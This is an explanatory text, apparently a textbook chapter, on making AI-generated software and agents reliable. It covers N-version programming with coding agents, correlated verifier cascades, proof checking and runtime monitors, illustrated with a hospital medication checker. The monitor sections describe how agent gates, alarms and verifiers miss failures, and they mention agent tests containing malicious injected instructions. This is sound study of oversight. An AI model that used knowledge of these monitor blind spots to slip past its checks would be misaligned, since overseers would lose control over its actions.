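A covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative. If coin B lands tails 60% of the time where coin A lands tails 40% of the time, and 40% where A lands tails 60%, then both land tails only 24% of the time. Two programs can therefore fail together less often than independence would predict if each method does well on the inputs where the other does badly. Even when the covariance is positive, one program from each method will fail together no more often than the average of an A–A pair and a B–B pair, because 2ab is never more than a² + b². The mixed pair can still fail together more often than two programs from the better method.

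### Student programmers and coding agents

Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption by having 27 students at two American universities each write a Pascal program for an imaginary anti-missile system. The program had to read up to 100 radar points, check 15 conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given size, and decide whether to launch an interceptor. Every program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran each program on a million random inputs and counted a failure whenever any of its 241 outputs differed from the corresponding output of a trusted reference program.

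Six programs never failed, and the average program failed on about 700 inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the 126 expected if they failed independently. Eight programs failed together on two of those inputs. About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program, and in a preliminary analysis, every shared fault appeared at both universities.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with coding agents, systems in which a model writes, runs and corrects code. They gave the original specification to 23 models in five agent systems and asked for programs in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 runs, 48 produced a program that passed 200 random tests. On a million random inputs, 27 of these programs never failed, while the worst failed 10,469 times. Two or more programs failed together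 on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently.

The ratio of 3.7 makes the agents look more independent than the students, but it depends heavily on one bad program. Nearly three-quarters of the expected 115 comes from chance overlaps with that program's 10,469 failures. Without it, the expected number drops to about 31, while the observed number stays at 429. (One student's program also failed far more often than the rest, so neither ratio is a good measure of dependence.)

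The published totals exactly fit a pattern in which 18 programs fail on the same 419 inputs and two others both fail on another 10. The group of 18 includes programs in all three languages. Of the 18, one is the program with 10,469 failures, another also fails on some further inputs, and the remaining 16 fail only on those 419.

### What voting bought

Ron and colleagues then simulated a majority vote for all 17,296 possible groups of three programs. On average, a single program failed on 387 inputs per million and a group failed on 131, so voting reduced failures by a factor of about three. If the programs had failed independently, the group's failure rate would have been about 3p², where p is the failure rate of a single program. That is 0.45 per million, a reduction by a factor of more than 800.

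A group of three fails on all 419 inputs if it contains at least two of the 18 programs with the shared mistake, as 31% of groups do. Those groups account for almost all of the average of 131. Adding programs reduces failures only slowly, since the same pattern implies that groups of five would average 111 failures per million.

Much of the improvement comes from protection against the one bad program. Without it, 17 of the remaining 47 programs have the shared mistake, and the average falls only from 173 failures for a single program to 123 for a group. The protection is still worth having, because the worst single program failed on 10,469 inputs and the worst group on 419.

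A hospital might instead run two programs and send the prescription to a pharmacist whenever the programs disagree. It would then miss an error only if both programs failed. For the average pair of these 48 programs, that happens on about 57 inputs per million, whereas independent failures would coincide on p², or 0.15 per million. The variance term in Eckhardt and Lee's formula therefore accounts for nearly all of the joint failures.

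No failures at all occurred in 68.5% of the groups of three, compared with 56% of the single programs. For a group chosen before the trial, a million clean tests give an upper bound of 3 failures per million at 95% confidence, by the rule of three. An engineer who picks a group because it was clean needs a correction for having had 17,296 to choose from. The simplest one gives

ln(17,296 / 0.05) / 1,000,000,

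or 12.8 failures per million. The same correction for picking a clean single program from the 48 gives 6.9, so the test record alone supports a stronger claim for the single program.

Multiplying the programs' failure rates would give a much lower figure, but this assumes that the programs fail independently, as it does for the two systems at Sizewell B. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify this assumption at the failure rates required of life-critical software.

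### Hard geometry and unclear wording

Ron and colleagues trace many of the shared failures to parts of the specification that are "particularly hard or ambiguous". Most seem to come from the hard parts. Two of the 15 conditions depend on whether three points can fit inside a circle of a given radius. The specification states this clearly, but many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which isn't always the smallest circle that contains them. Three points almost in a straight line, 2 cm from end to end, fit inside a circle with a radius of about 1 cm, but the circle that passes through them may be metres across.

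Two other conditions, which involve angles close to 180 degrees, are ambiguous because the requirements don't specify whether to measure the angle on the inside or the outside. Both methods give the same answer in exact arithmetic, but the specification also requires a comparison function that ignores very small differences, and with that function the methods can disagree near the threshold. The failing programs from Gemini 3.1 Pro used one method and the reference program used the other. Whether their answers count as failures depends on which method the customer intended.

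The students also made mistakes with angles. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives different results in borderline cases because the comparison function ignores small differences. More than one forgot that three points are in line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson do not blame the specification for any of the shared faults, since they had already corrected it after an earlier experiment. They suggest that some parts of a problem are hard for everyone, or that compilers and tests are better at catching mistakes that only one person makes. Short acceptance tests miss some shared mistakes. One that affects 419 inputs in a million has a 92% chance of going undetected in 200 random tests.

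A *common-mode failure* occurs when several components fail from one shared cause. In medication software, the cause could be a guideline that allows 4 g of paracetamol "a day", which might mean either a calendar day or any 24 hours. If every program uses calendar days, all of them will accept 4 g just before midnight and another 4 g just after it. One remedy is to have separate teams also write the specification. Knight and Leveson describe a project that produced two independent specifications in a formal language and checked mathematically that they were consistent before programming began.

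Extra programs can also help find faults before deployment. If an engineer picks two of the 48 agent-written programs at random, there is a 48% chance that exactly one has the circle mistake, so comparing their outputs on enough inputs would expose it. There is a 14% chance that both have it and agree on the wrong answer. With five programs, the chance that all of them have it is only 0.5%. About 7,150 random inputs give a 95% chance of including at least one of the 419. Nobody has to work out the correct answers in advance, because a person only needs to look at the disagreements. As with models that answer questions, though, comparison can't reveal a mistake that every program makes.

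### Which differences helped

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) evaluates programs that twelve models wrote for 224 programming-contest problems, in five languages and with three styles of prompt. The largest available models were not included. The researchers discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests and ran the rest on about 30 more tests per problem. They then measured how much a three-way vote improved the chance of passing every test, as a share of the improvement that independent failures would have given.

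| What varies between versions | Share of gain when it is the same | Share of gain when it differs |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 27% | 44% |
| Programming language | 37% | 44% |
| Prompt style | 41% | 44% |

Using different models helped most. Changing the prompt style made little difference, even though one of the three styles asked for an unconventional solution. On average, reliability rose from 88% for a single program to 90% with three and 91% with five. No mixture beat the best single model, GPT-OSS, which reached 98% alone and 97% when combined with GPT-4.1 mini.

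Programs that fail on different tests may still share a misunderstanding. Nogueira and colleagues examined 34 faulty programs for a problem about connected values on a grid. They found 16 patterns of failure, but most arose because the programs relied on overall quantities, such as the grid's dimensions, when the answer depended on the layout. An engineer who looked only at the test results would have overestimated how different these programs were.

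Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, compared programs from 14 models with thousands that people had submitted to a contest website before models commonly wrote code. They discarded the least reliable programs from each group until the groups had the same average failure rate, p. They studied pairs that fail only when both programs fail, and measured the improvement from pairing by dividing the single-program failure rate by the pair failure rate. This ratio would be 1/p if the programs failed independently.

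| Pair | Improvement on "3n+1" at p = 1 in 10,000 | Improvement on "Factovisors" at p = 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Two human-written programs | 168 | 212 |
| Two model-written programs | 3,345 | 119 |
| One of each | 6,342 | 407 |
| If failures were independent | 10,000 | 100,000 |

Pairs of one human-written and one model-written program did best on both problems. The 3n+1 problem gives two whole numbers and asks for the longest calculation of a certain kind starting from any number between them. On 3,725 of the 5,000 tests, about 43% of the human-written programs failed, compared with about 2.5% of those from commercial models. Exactly 3,725 tests have the larger number first, so the human programmers probably assumed that the smaller number always came first. For some groups of programs on this problem, human–model pairs failed together less often than they would have if their failures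 were independent, as Littlewood and Miller had said was possible.

The largest ratios in this study should be read with caution. With 5,000 tests, a program that fails at all has a measured failure rate of at least 1 in 5,000. If a group averages 1 in 100,000, nearly every program in it passed every test, and the ratio depends on how the failures of the few faulty programs happen to overlap. On 3n+1, pairing human-written programs with those from the smaller, locally run models gave an improvement factor of more than 2.9 million, 29 times what independence predicts. Almeida and colleagues themselves call this figure deceptive. The human-written programs are also historical, and a programmer who uses a model today may repeat the model's mistakes.

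The three recent studies disagree about how much it helps to use different programming languages. In Almeida and colleagues' data for 3n+1, pairing model-written C++ and Java programs gave an improvement of 44,378 at p = 1 in 20,000, more than twice the figure for independence. Nogueira and colleagues found only a modest benefit. Ron and colleagues' experiment produced 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both programs had failures, and in 81 of these pairs the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs. Changing the language can remove mistakes that depend on it, such as exceeding the largest number that a variable can hold. It is less likely to help when the model misunderstands the problem, because a model that chooses the wrong circle when writing Pascal can easily make the same mistake in Rust.

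### Variants with a proof of equivalence

For small functions, an engineer can sometimes replace tests with a proof. In *Galápagos*, Ron, Gaspar and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o write 600 variants, in C and Go, of 30 existing C functions from cryptography and multimedia software. A formal checker tried to prove that each variant gives the same output as the original for every possible input. Of the 600 variants, 455 passed the ordinary tests, but the checker proved only about 170 of those equivalent to the originals. One variant that passed its tests gave a different answer from the original for the inputs 131,074 and 51,111,936.

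The finished program runs the proven variants together and stops if their outputs differ. Since the variants are equivalent as written, a disagreement suggests that the compiler mistranslated one of them into machine code. Galápagos protects against this kind of fault, but it can't correct errors in the original function. If a dose calculator contains the wrong maximum dose, every proven variant will contain it too.

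## How much reliability does each added verifier buy?

In the Galápagos experiment, a formal checker could prove fewer than half of the 455 program variants that passed the ordinary tests correct. A *verifier* is a model, program or person that accepts or rejects a proposed answer. No formal checker exists for an alert written in English about a particular patient, so engineers usually ask another model to review it. Sometimes they use a verifier cascade, a series of reviews in which any one can reject the alert.

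### What one check does to the odds

Suppose a generator (the model that proposes answers) is right 90% of the time. A verifier accepts 95% of the correct answers (its true-accept rate, t) and 20% of the wrong ones (its false-accept rate, f). Out of 1,000 answers, it accepts 855 of the 900 correct ones and 20 of the 100 wrong ones. So 2.3% of the accepted answers are wrong, down from 10% before verification.

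Aksu gives the general rule. The odds of correctness are the number of correct answers for each wrong one, or p/(1 − p) if a share p is correct. Acceptance keeps a share t of the correct answers and a share f of the wrong ones, so

odds after acceptance = odds before × t/f.

In the example, the odds rise from 9 to 9 × 4.75 = 42.75. If a second verifier has the same rates and its mistakes are independent of the first one's, it multiplies the odds by 4.75 again. The share of wrong answers falls to 0.49% after two checks, 0.10% after three and 0.005% after five. The number of checks needed for a target is

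k = ln(target odds / starting odds) / ln(t/f),

rounded up, so each further tenfold cut in errors costs about one and a half more checks. The price is that five checks also throw out 23% of the correct answers.

A verifier's effect on the odds that an accepted answer is correct depends only on the ratio t/f, where t is the share of correct answers it accepts and f is the share of wrong ones. A strict verifier that accepts 50% of correct answers and 1% of wrong ones multiplies the odds by 50, while one that accepts 99% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones multiplies them by 9.9. If t equals f, the verifier leaves the odds unchanged, and so does adding more copies of it.

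The result also depends on what happens to rejected answers. Many systems ask the generator again until an answer passes, and Aksu assumes that every attempt has the same chance of being right. Suppose instead that the generator is always right on 90% of questions and always wrong on the other 10%. With one attempt per question and one check, 2.3% of the returned answers are wrong, as before. With up to ten attempts, a wrong answer eventually passes on 89% of the questions the generator always gets wrong, and 9.0% of the returned answers are wrong, nearly as many as the 10% with no check. Sending rejected prescriptions to a pharmacist instead of retrying avoids this problem.

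Retrying may not get a correct answer accepted either. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, had a small Qwen model answer each of 24,998 maths problems eight times and used a rule-based checker to compare the answers with the known solutions. Such checkers often reject correct answers in unusual notation, and a model tends to use the same notation every time. The checker's errors on answers to the same problem had a correlation of 0.53, which makes eight answers equivalent to 1.70 independent ones. Some of that correlation may come from problems differing in difficulty.

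### Errors that pass one check tend to pass the next

The odds rule multiplies the odds by the same t/f at every check, which assumes that all errors are equally easy to catch. Suppose a generator makes 100 errors. Half are obvious and pass a check 10% of the time, and half are subtle and pass 50% of the time, so f is 30% on average. The first check lets through 30 errors, of which 5 are obvious and 25 are subtle. Because most of the remaining errors are subtle, the second check accepts 13 of the 30, or 43%.

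Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, works out what this does to a long cascade. Each error has its own f, and a share E[fᵏ] of all errors passes k checks. If the verifiers accept every correct answer, the odds after k checks are the starting odds divided by E[fᵏ]. The correlation between two verdicts on the same error is

ρ = Var(f) / (f̄(1 − f̄)),

where f̄ is the average of f. This is the formula for two votes on the same question, with f in place of q.

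The table assumes a generator that is right half the time and f̄ = 0.3. The third column also assumes that ρ = 0.3 and that f follows a beta distribution, a standard choice for quantities between 0 and 1. The last column follows from Han's formulas.

| Checks | Accepted answers that are correct, if checks are independent | Same, if ρ = 0.3 | Remaining errors that the latest check accepts, if ρ = 0.3 |
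|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9% | 76.9% | 30% |
| 2 | 91.7% | 86.7% | 51% |
| 3 | 97.4% | 91.3% | 62% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 95.3% | 74% |
| 10 | 99.9994% | 98.2% | 86% |

The first check improves reliability by exactly as much as the odds rule predicts, but later checks add less than the rule predicts. In this example, the error rate after ten checks is about 3,000 times what it would be if the checks were independent. Doubling the number of checks eventually divides the error rate by only about three. Getting it below 1 in 10,000 would take 8 independent checks but about 266 correlated ones.

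These figures come from a mathematical model, not from real verifiers. Han tested the method on simulated verdicts. From eight verdicts on each error, it predicted that 95.4% of answers would be correct after five checks, and the true figure was 95.3%. But the simulated errors followed the same beta distribution that the method assumes, so the test doesn't show that real errors follow it. The model also treats checks as interchangeable, which suits repeated calls to one verifier better than a mix of verifiers.

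### Errors that no check catches

Some errors may pass every check. An alert based on an outdated maximum dose would do so if all the verifiers consult the same outdated package insert. If a share s of the generator's errors is like this, endless checks remove all the others and leave reliability at

p / (p + (1 − p)s).

Suppose 10% of answers are wrong and 5% of those errors always pass. Out of 1,000 answers, 900 are correct and 5 are errors that no verifier will catch. Reliability therefore cannot exceed 900/905, or 99.45%, however many verifiers are added. Those 5 in 1,000 are the co-failure rate c of the generator and its verifiers. An error rate below 1 in 10,000 would require that no more than about 1 in 1,100 errors always pass.

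A different kind of check can raise the ceiling. If the hospital adds a verifier that looks doses up in a current reference and catches four of those five errors, the error rate at the ceiling drops from 0.55% to 0.11%. Han recommends spending money on verifiers that use another model family or another source of evidence once the measured correlation is high. The verifier's method can matter too. In *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) got better results from small models by having them compare the reasoning where candidate answers diverge than by having them judge whole answers.

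### When another check does harm

So far we have assumed that the correlated verifiers accept every correct answer, but real verifiers reject some. If each check on the same 1,000 answers accepts 95% of the correct ones, all 5 uncatchable errors and 20% of the other 95 errors, the share of wrong answers among those accepted falls from 2.7% after one check to 0.70% after four. It then rises to 0.92% after ten checks and 6.7% after fifty, because each check removes more correct answers while the five uncatchable errors remain.

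This can happen even when every error has some chance of being caught. In another of Han's calculated examples, f varies as in the table and t also varies between correct answers, with an average of 67%. Starting from 50%, reliability rises to 69.0% after one check and 78.7% after five, then falls to 62.3% after twenty. If the checks were independent, it would be almost 100% after twenty. A check helps only if it accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones among the answers that passed every earlier check. The sixth check accepts 77.7% of the remaining wrong answers and 76.5% of the remaining correct ones, so it lowers reliability.

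Regenerating rejected answers doesn't seem to change the proportion of correct answers among those returned, because each new answer has to pass the same checks. Han's suggestion that regeneration turns false rejections into a loss of time rather than accuracy therefore seems wrong.

If a pharmacist handles every rejected prescription, an extra check can never increase the share of all prescriptions with a wrong accepted answer. But the pharmacist's workload grows. In the example with 1,000 answers, four checks send 26% of them to the pharmacist and fifty checks send 93%. The hospital has to decide whether to bound the failure rate among accepted answers or among all prescriptions.

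### Estimating the correlation from two verdicts

An engineer can measure ρ with two verdicts on each of a collection of known errors. Let m₁ be the share of all verdicts that accept, and m₂ the share of errors accepted both times. Then

ρ = (m₂ − m₁²) / (m₁(1 − m₁)).

If the verifier checks each of 1,000 errors twice, accepts 30% on average, and accepts 153 both times, ρ is (0.153 − 0.09)/0.21 = 0.3. The errors have to come from the generator that the system will use, because a verifier that is good at spotting another model's mistakes may be bad at spotting this one's. If the generator gets 1% of prescriptions wrong, a hospital must grade about 100,000 answers to find 1,000 errors.

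Two verdicts per answer are not enough to estimate closely how reliable the system could become with more checks. If 30% of errors pass one check and 15.3% pass two, it may be that no errors always pass, or that 11.4% always pass and the rest each have a 21% chance of passing any given check. If the checks never reject a correct answer and the generator is wrong 10% of the time, the error rate among accepted answers after unlimited checks could be anywhere from zero to 1.25%.

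More verdicts narrow the range slowly. Han simulated two cases in which 10% of errors were stubborn. These errors passed every check in the first case and 97% of checks in the second. Starting from 50% reliability, unlimited checks would reach 91% in the first case and 100% in the second, yet the data looked almost identical with five verdicts per error. It took fifty verdicts per error to tell the cases apart. Systems in practice may use far too few checks for the difference to matter, but an engineer who wants to claim an error rate of 1 in 10,000 can't ignore it.

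### Models checking their own work

The simplest verifier to add is the generator itself, rereading its own output. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested whether models fail to correct their own mistakes because they lack the knowledge to do so. The experiment placed the same mistake in either the user's message or the model's own response, then let the model continue. One model explained the mistake when a user proposed that 1 + 1 = 3, but stopped without correcting it when "3" was in its own response.

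Across the 14 open models without extended reasoning that Tsui tested, the success rate was on average 64.5% lower when the mistake was in the model's own response. This number compares two success rates on errors the experimenter planted, so it is not the share of self-generated errors that survive self-checking, which is how Han cites it. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake removed 89.3% of the gap. Models trained to reason at length showed little or no gap, so this weakness is probably less important for current systems than for those 14 models.

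More worryingly, when Tsui showed models errors they had really made and left uncorrected, presented as someone else's, the models fixed only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They may have been unable to recognise the rest in any form. Fixing an error is harder than rejecting it, so these figures don't translate directly into a false-accept rate. Using a fresh call for the review is easy and worth doing, but the reviewer will probably share most of the generator's blind spots.

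Using a different model as the verifier doesn't guarantee a low f, because f also depends on which model made the errors. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models judge one another's answers to 4,444 questions in maths, general knowledge and reasoning. On maths, Qwen2.5 72B had a false-accept rate of 0.32 on wrong answers from Llama 3.1 8B and 0.83 on those from the much stronger Qwen3 32B. The two Qwen models are related, which may explain part of the difference, but nearly all verifiers did worse against stronger generators in all three subjects.

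Weak models often contradict themselves or make surface slips. Strong models tend to miss a case early and then reason consistently, so the solution looks sound. Suppose a generator is right 90% of the time and its verifier accepts every correct answer. If the verifier also accepts 32% of wrong answers (f = 0.32), one check reduces the error rate among accepted answers from 10% to 3.4%. At f = 0.83, the rate only falls to 8.4%. These models are all old now, but a hospital's measured f will probably be out of date once it upgrades its generator.

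Harder questions mainly lowered t, the rate at which verifiers accept correct answers. Verifiers often solved the problem themselves and compared answers, and on hard problems their own solutions were often wrong. In the hard group, 39.1% of the reviews that rejected a correct answer contained a wrong solution by the verifier. A better verifier had limited benefit when the generator was strong. Zhou and colleagues found that with strong generators, GPT-4o and the far smaller Qwen2.5 7B each improved accuracy by at most about 10 percentage points.

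### Escalation with a guarantee

Instead of requiring several verifiers to agree, a system can let one decide and call the next only when the first is unsure. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, used this design for judges that choose the better of two responses. A cheap model judges first. If its confidence is below a threshold, a more expensive model takes over, and if no model is confident enough, the system abstains. The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set,

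P(the judge agrees with the human majority | some judge answers) ≥ 1 − α.

Each judge's threshold comes from the stepwise method that Angelopoulos and Bates describe for abstention. The second judge's threshold uses only the calibration examples on which the first judge abstained, and the third judge's uses only those on which both abstained. With three judges, each bound fails with probability at most δ/3, so by the union bound the chance that any fails is at most δ. The whole system's disagreement rate is a weighted average of the three judges' rates, so it can't exceed the largest.

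This proof doesn't require the judges to err independently, because it never multiplies their error rates. For the same reason, adding judges doesn't push the error rate below α, but it does let the system answer more cases or answer them more cheaply.

Jung and colleagues tested a cascade of Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on comparisons of chatbot responses, with 500 calibration examples, a target of 85% agreement with people and δ = 10%. When GPT-4 judged every case, it agreed with people about 78% of the time. The cascade answered 63.2% of cases and met the target in 91.0% of 1,000 random splits, with GPT-4 making only 17.5% of the cascade's judgements. A simpler method picked a threshold for GPT-4 from the observed agreement, without a confidence bound, and met the target in 54.4% of splits.

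Confidence scores greatly affected how many cases the system could answer. The judges' own probabilities were overconfident, so the researchers showed each judge examples of several people's past choices and averaged its predictions of what those people would choose. The cases on which the system abstained were harder for people too. Annotators agreed with their own majority on 81.5% of those cases and 90.2% of the cases the system answered.

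A medication checker could use the same scheme, with a pharmacist as the last resort, but labelling would be the obstacle. For a disagreement rate of at most 0.1% with three judges and δ = 5%, each judge must answer about 4,100 labelled calibration cases without a disagreement. The target would also be meaningless if pharmacists disagree with one another on more than one case in a thousand, as they surely do when judging a frail patient's heart drugs.

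### Tests and proof checkers

Programs can serve as verifiers when the answer is a program or a proof. Random testing fits Han's model almost exactly, because each test is a separate check and each faulty program has its own chance of passing it. A program that fails on half of all inputs is almost certain to fail at least one of 200 tests, but a program with the circle mistake from Ron and colleagues' experiment usually passes all of them. Adding tests never causes a correct program to be rejected if the expected results are right. But if the person who wrote the expected results misread the specification, a program based on the same misreading passes every test.

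A proof checker goes further, because it accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. Its f is essentially zero for the exact statement it checks, so a single acceptance is enough. Retrying does no harm, because the checker will reject every bad proof, however many the model submits. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that this makes proof writing one of the best uses of language models: "It doesn't matter if they hallucinate nonsense". The checker is a small program that people have verified separately, so they need not trust the model that wrote the proof.

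Until recently, writing proofs took too much effort for this method to be used on most software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude, using tools from the company Theorem, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. It also found bugs that had gone undetected for years. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software with generated inputs to try to make it crash. When such tests find no crashes, they support only a statistical bound, at best the one given by the rule of three, whereas a proof covers every input in its scope. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), but nobody has to read them.

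Someone does have to read what the proofs establish. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that, from 239 specified entry points and on inputs under 64 MB, the programs exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. The proofs assume a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system. They don't cover code that uses a library through other entry points, or any mismatch between the model and a real machine. A library can satisfy such a theorem and still return the wrong result.

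Mistakes do occur in the statement being proved. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes how the company checked the mathematics behind its VEIL design. An error in the trusted base (the part that the proofs assume is correct) made one theorem weaker than the claim in the accompanying paper. A proof checker can't detect this, because the weaker theorem is also true. Claude had proved the stronger version as an intermediate step. The team found most of the problems it reports only after building a tool to help people audit the work.

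A proof could show that the medication checker never accepts a daily dose above the maximum in its table, whatever order it receives. The hospital would still need a pharmacist to confirm that the table has the right maximum for paracetamol and that "a day" means any 24-hour period.

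## What can a runtime monitor promise?

A hospital can also stop excessive doses without proving anything about its checker. It can put a small program between the checker and the dispensing system to refuse any order above the maximum. This program is one kind of runtime monitor. *Watchdogs and Oracles* (Ferrando, 2025) suggests that regulators may come to require monitors because nobody can fully verify the internals of a language model.

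Monitors do three jobs. Some check each action against a fixed rule and block any that break it. Others gather evidence during a run and raise an alarm if the run seems to be failing. Drift detectors compare many runs, looking for signs that the system or its inputs have changed.

### Rules that block forbidden actions

In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) works out which policies a program can enforce on an agent by blocking its actions. An agent here is a model that acts through tools such as email or bank transfers. The program, called a *gate*, sees each proposed action before it takes effect. Ray counts a policy as enforced only if no run breaks it and the gate never interferes with a run that would have complied.

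A gate can meet both requirements only if every violation happens at a definite step and cannot be repaired later. The gate must also be able to detect that step from its record of past actions and the facts it receives. It then enforces the policy by blocking any action that would complete a violation.

"No patient receives more than 4 g of paracetamol in any 24 hours" is a policy of this kind, because the gate can record each patient's doses and add them up. Ray's counterexample is the policy that every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation. However long the wait, the confirmation might still come, so no single step breaks the policy. If the gate allows the payment, it can't take the money back if no confirmation arrives. If it blocks the payment, it interferes with runs in which the confirmation would have arrived. An engineer can often avoid this problem by reversing the order,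 because a gate can enforce "no payment before confirmation" and "no high-risk drug leaves the pharmacy before a pharmacist's review".

If the monitor's rule and inputs are correct, no run will break the rule, however bad the model is, so the guarantee has no error probability. But the guarantee covers only what the rule forbids. A rule that only limits doses, for example, still allows a permitted dose of the wrong drug.

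Wrong inputs weaken the monitor's guarantee further. Suppose a model call reads doses from free-text notes and misreads one in 1,000. A single misreading can make a 24-hour total based on six orders wrong, so by the union bound the gate could make a wrong decision up to 0.6% of the time.

The rules can also contain mistakes. Ray proves that in a sufficiently rich rule language, no program can always tell whether a set of rules could ever block anything. A program can check this for simpler rules, such as spending caps and withdrawn permissions. The check is useful because a log with no blocked actions could mean either that nobody broke the rules or that the rules can never block anything.

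Some policies depend on a judgement, such as whether an email contains personal information. For these, a model can score each action, and conformal calibration can set a threshold that limits missed violations. Suppose each run has up to 50 actions and the share of unsafe runs must stay below 1%. The simplest method limits misses to 0.02% per action, which requires at least 4,999 labelled violations. Calibrating on whole runs requires at least 99 labelled runs.

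Ray tested 23 model judges on 132 short instructions, 35 of which were violations. With a 5% limit on misses, every judge's gate had to block every instruction, because that limit requires at least 19 violations for calibration and only about half of the 35 were available. With a 10% limit, a gate using Gemma 2 9B missed 1.0% of the violations but blocked 78% of the permitted instructions.

Blocking an action also changes what the agent does next. Two agents can behave identically without a gate, yet after a block one stops and the other proposes a new violation. Tests on recorded runs therefore don't give the failure rate of the system with the gate switched on. When Ray ran 389 tasks containing malicious instructions both with and without one of the gates, 29 attacks succeeded only without it and 22 succeeded only with it. (Ordinary variation between runs may explain some of these.)

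### Handing over to a simple controller

Blocking an action is safe only when doing nothing is safe. Ray's theorem assumes that a blocked action has no effect, which leaves out harm caused by delay. A patient with sepsis may die waiting for an antibiotic, and a moving car still needs to be steered.

Lui Sha and colleagues developed the Simplex design at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute in the 1990s. It pairs a simple, thoroughly verified controller with a more capable but less trusted one that normally runs the system. A switch hands over control while the simple controller can still keep the system safe.

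For example, a car travelling at 20 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle needs 40 metres to stop if the simple controller brakes at 5 m/s². The switch checks the car every tenth of a second, and the car can accelerate at up to 3 m/s². In the worst case, the complex controller accelerates at that rate until the next check. The car covers about 2 metres in that time and then needs about 41.2 metres to stop. The switch must therefore start braking if the gap is less than 43.3 metres, rounded up.

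The guarantee follows by induction. If the simple controller can keep the car safe now, then either it takes over and does so, or the complex controller runs for one more interval, after which the simple controller can still keep the car safe. This holds whatever the complex controller does, even if it is a language model that is usually wrong, provided that the sensors, the brakes and the switch work as specified. For example, on a wet road where the car can brake at only 3 m/s², stopping takes 67 metres, so the switch acts too late.

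For the medication checker, the fallback is a pharmacist following the usual manual procedure. If an antibiotic is due within an hour and a manual review takes 20 minutes, the switch must hand over any undecided order within 40 minutes. Pharmacists also make mistakes, so the guarantee becomes statistical again.

### Alarms while a run is in progress

Many failures break no rule that anyone could write down in advance. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, use a verifier that scores each step of a run, and turn its scores into an alarm. After step t, the monitor calculates the likelihood ratio

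Mₜ = P(scores so far | failing run) / P(scores so far | successful run),

and it raises an alarm if this reaches 1/α. In successful runs the ratio has an average of 1 at every step, so by Ville's inequality it ever reaches 1/α in at most a share α of them.

Suppose the verifier marks each step good or bad, independently of the other steps. It marks 10% of steps bad in successful runs and 40% in failing runs. A bad mark then multiplies the ratio by 4, and a good mark multiplies it by 2/3. At α = 5% the alarm threshold is 20, and a five-step run reaches it only with three or more bad marks. That happens in 0.9% of successful runs, well within the 5% limit, but in only 32% of failing runs, so the monitor misses 68% of failures.

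A monitor can satisfy its bound on false alarms and still miss every failure. This would happen if the verifier's marks had no relation to success, because the ratio would stay at 1 and the monitor would never raise an alarm.

In practice, nobody knows the two probabilities in the ratio. Sadhuka and colleagues estimate the ratio with a classifier trained on labelled runs, so the threshold 1/α is no longer guaranteed to work. They therefore take a separate set of successful runs, record the highest ratio in each, and choose a threshold that, with a stated confidence level, at most a share α of future successful runs will exceed. For α = 1% and 95% confidence, this requires at least 299 successful runs, the same as the number of clean tests needed for a 1% bound.

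A monitor that stops every run to which the verifier gives less than a 1% chance of success can stop many runs that would have succeeded, even if the verifier's probabilities are accurate. Suppose 99% of runs have a 0.5% chance of success and the other 1% have a 50% chance. The first group would produce about half of all successes, and the monitor would stop every run in it.

The experiments covered three agents and six collections of questions. The table gives results with a 40% limit on false alarms for HotpotQA, whose questions require combining information from several documents.

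| Monitor | Successful runs flagged | Failing runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's own score | 60% | 84% |
| Estimated ratio, threshold based on 1/α | 41% | 84% |
| Verifier's score, calibrated threshold | 12% | 36% |
| Estimated ratio, calibrated threshold | 31% | 78% |

The last monitor did best among those that stayed within the limit. A 40% limit may be acceptable for saving computation on hopeless runs, which was one aim of the work, but it would overwhelm a pharmacist. Even with that limit, 22% of failing runs finished without an alarm.

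*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) found that a simpler monitor does about as well. It raises an alarm when the verifier's score falls below a single calibrated threshold. On maths problems, it caught roughly as many failures as the calibrated ratio and caught them earlier, about halfway through the solution. The version with the uncalibrated 1/α threshold exceeded its false-alarm limits of 5% and 10% when monitoring Mistral 7B.

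The choice of verifier mattered more than the choice of statistics. With a 30% limit on false alarms, monitors using a separate verifier caught over 90% of Mistral's wrong solutions. Monitors using Mistral's own token probabilities, which require no extra computation, caught about half. But a verifier can share weaknesses with the model it checks, and no threshold will catch an error that the verifier scores highly.

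### Limits on missed failures

An engineer can limit misses instead of false alarms by calibrating on failing runs. Schirmer and colleagues do this by choosing the least sensitive threshold that keeps misses within the limit, and their monitor raises many more false alarms when the limit is strict. They write that no earlier monitor for language models could limit misses. But Sadhuka and colleagues point out that their own method would limit misses if the failing and successful runs were swapped.

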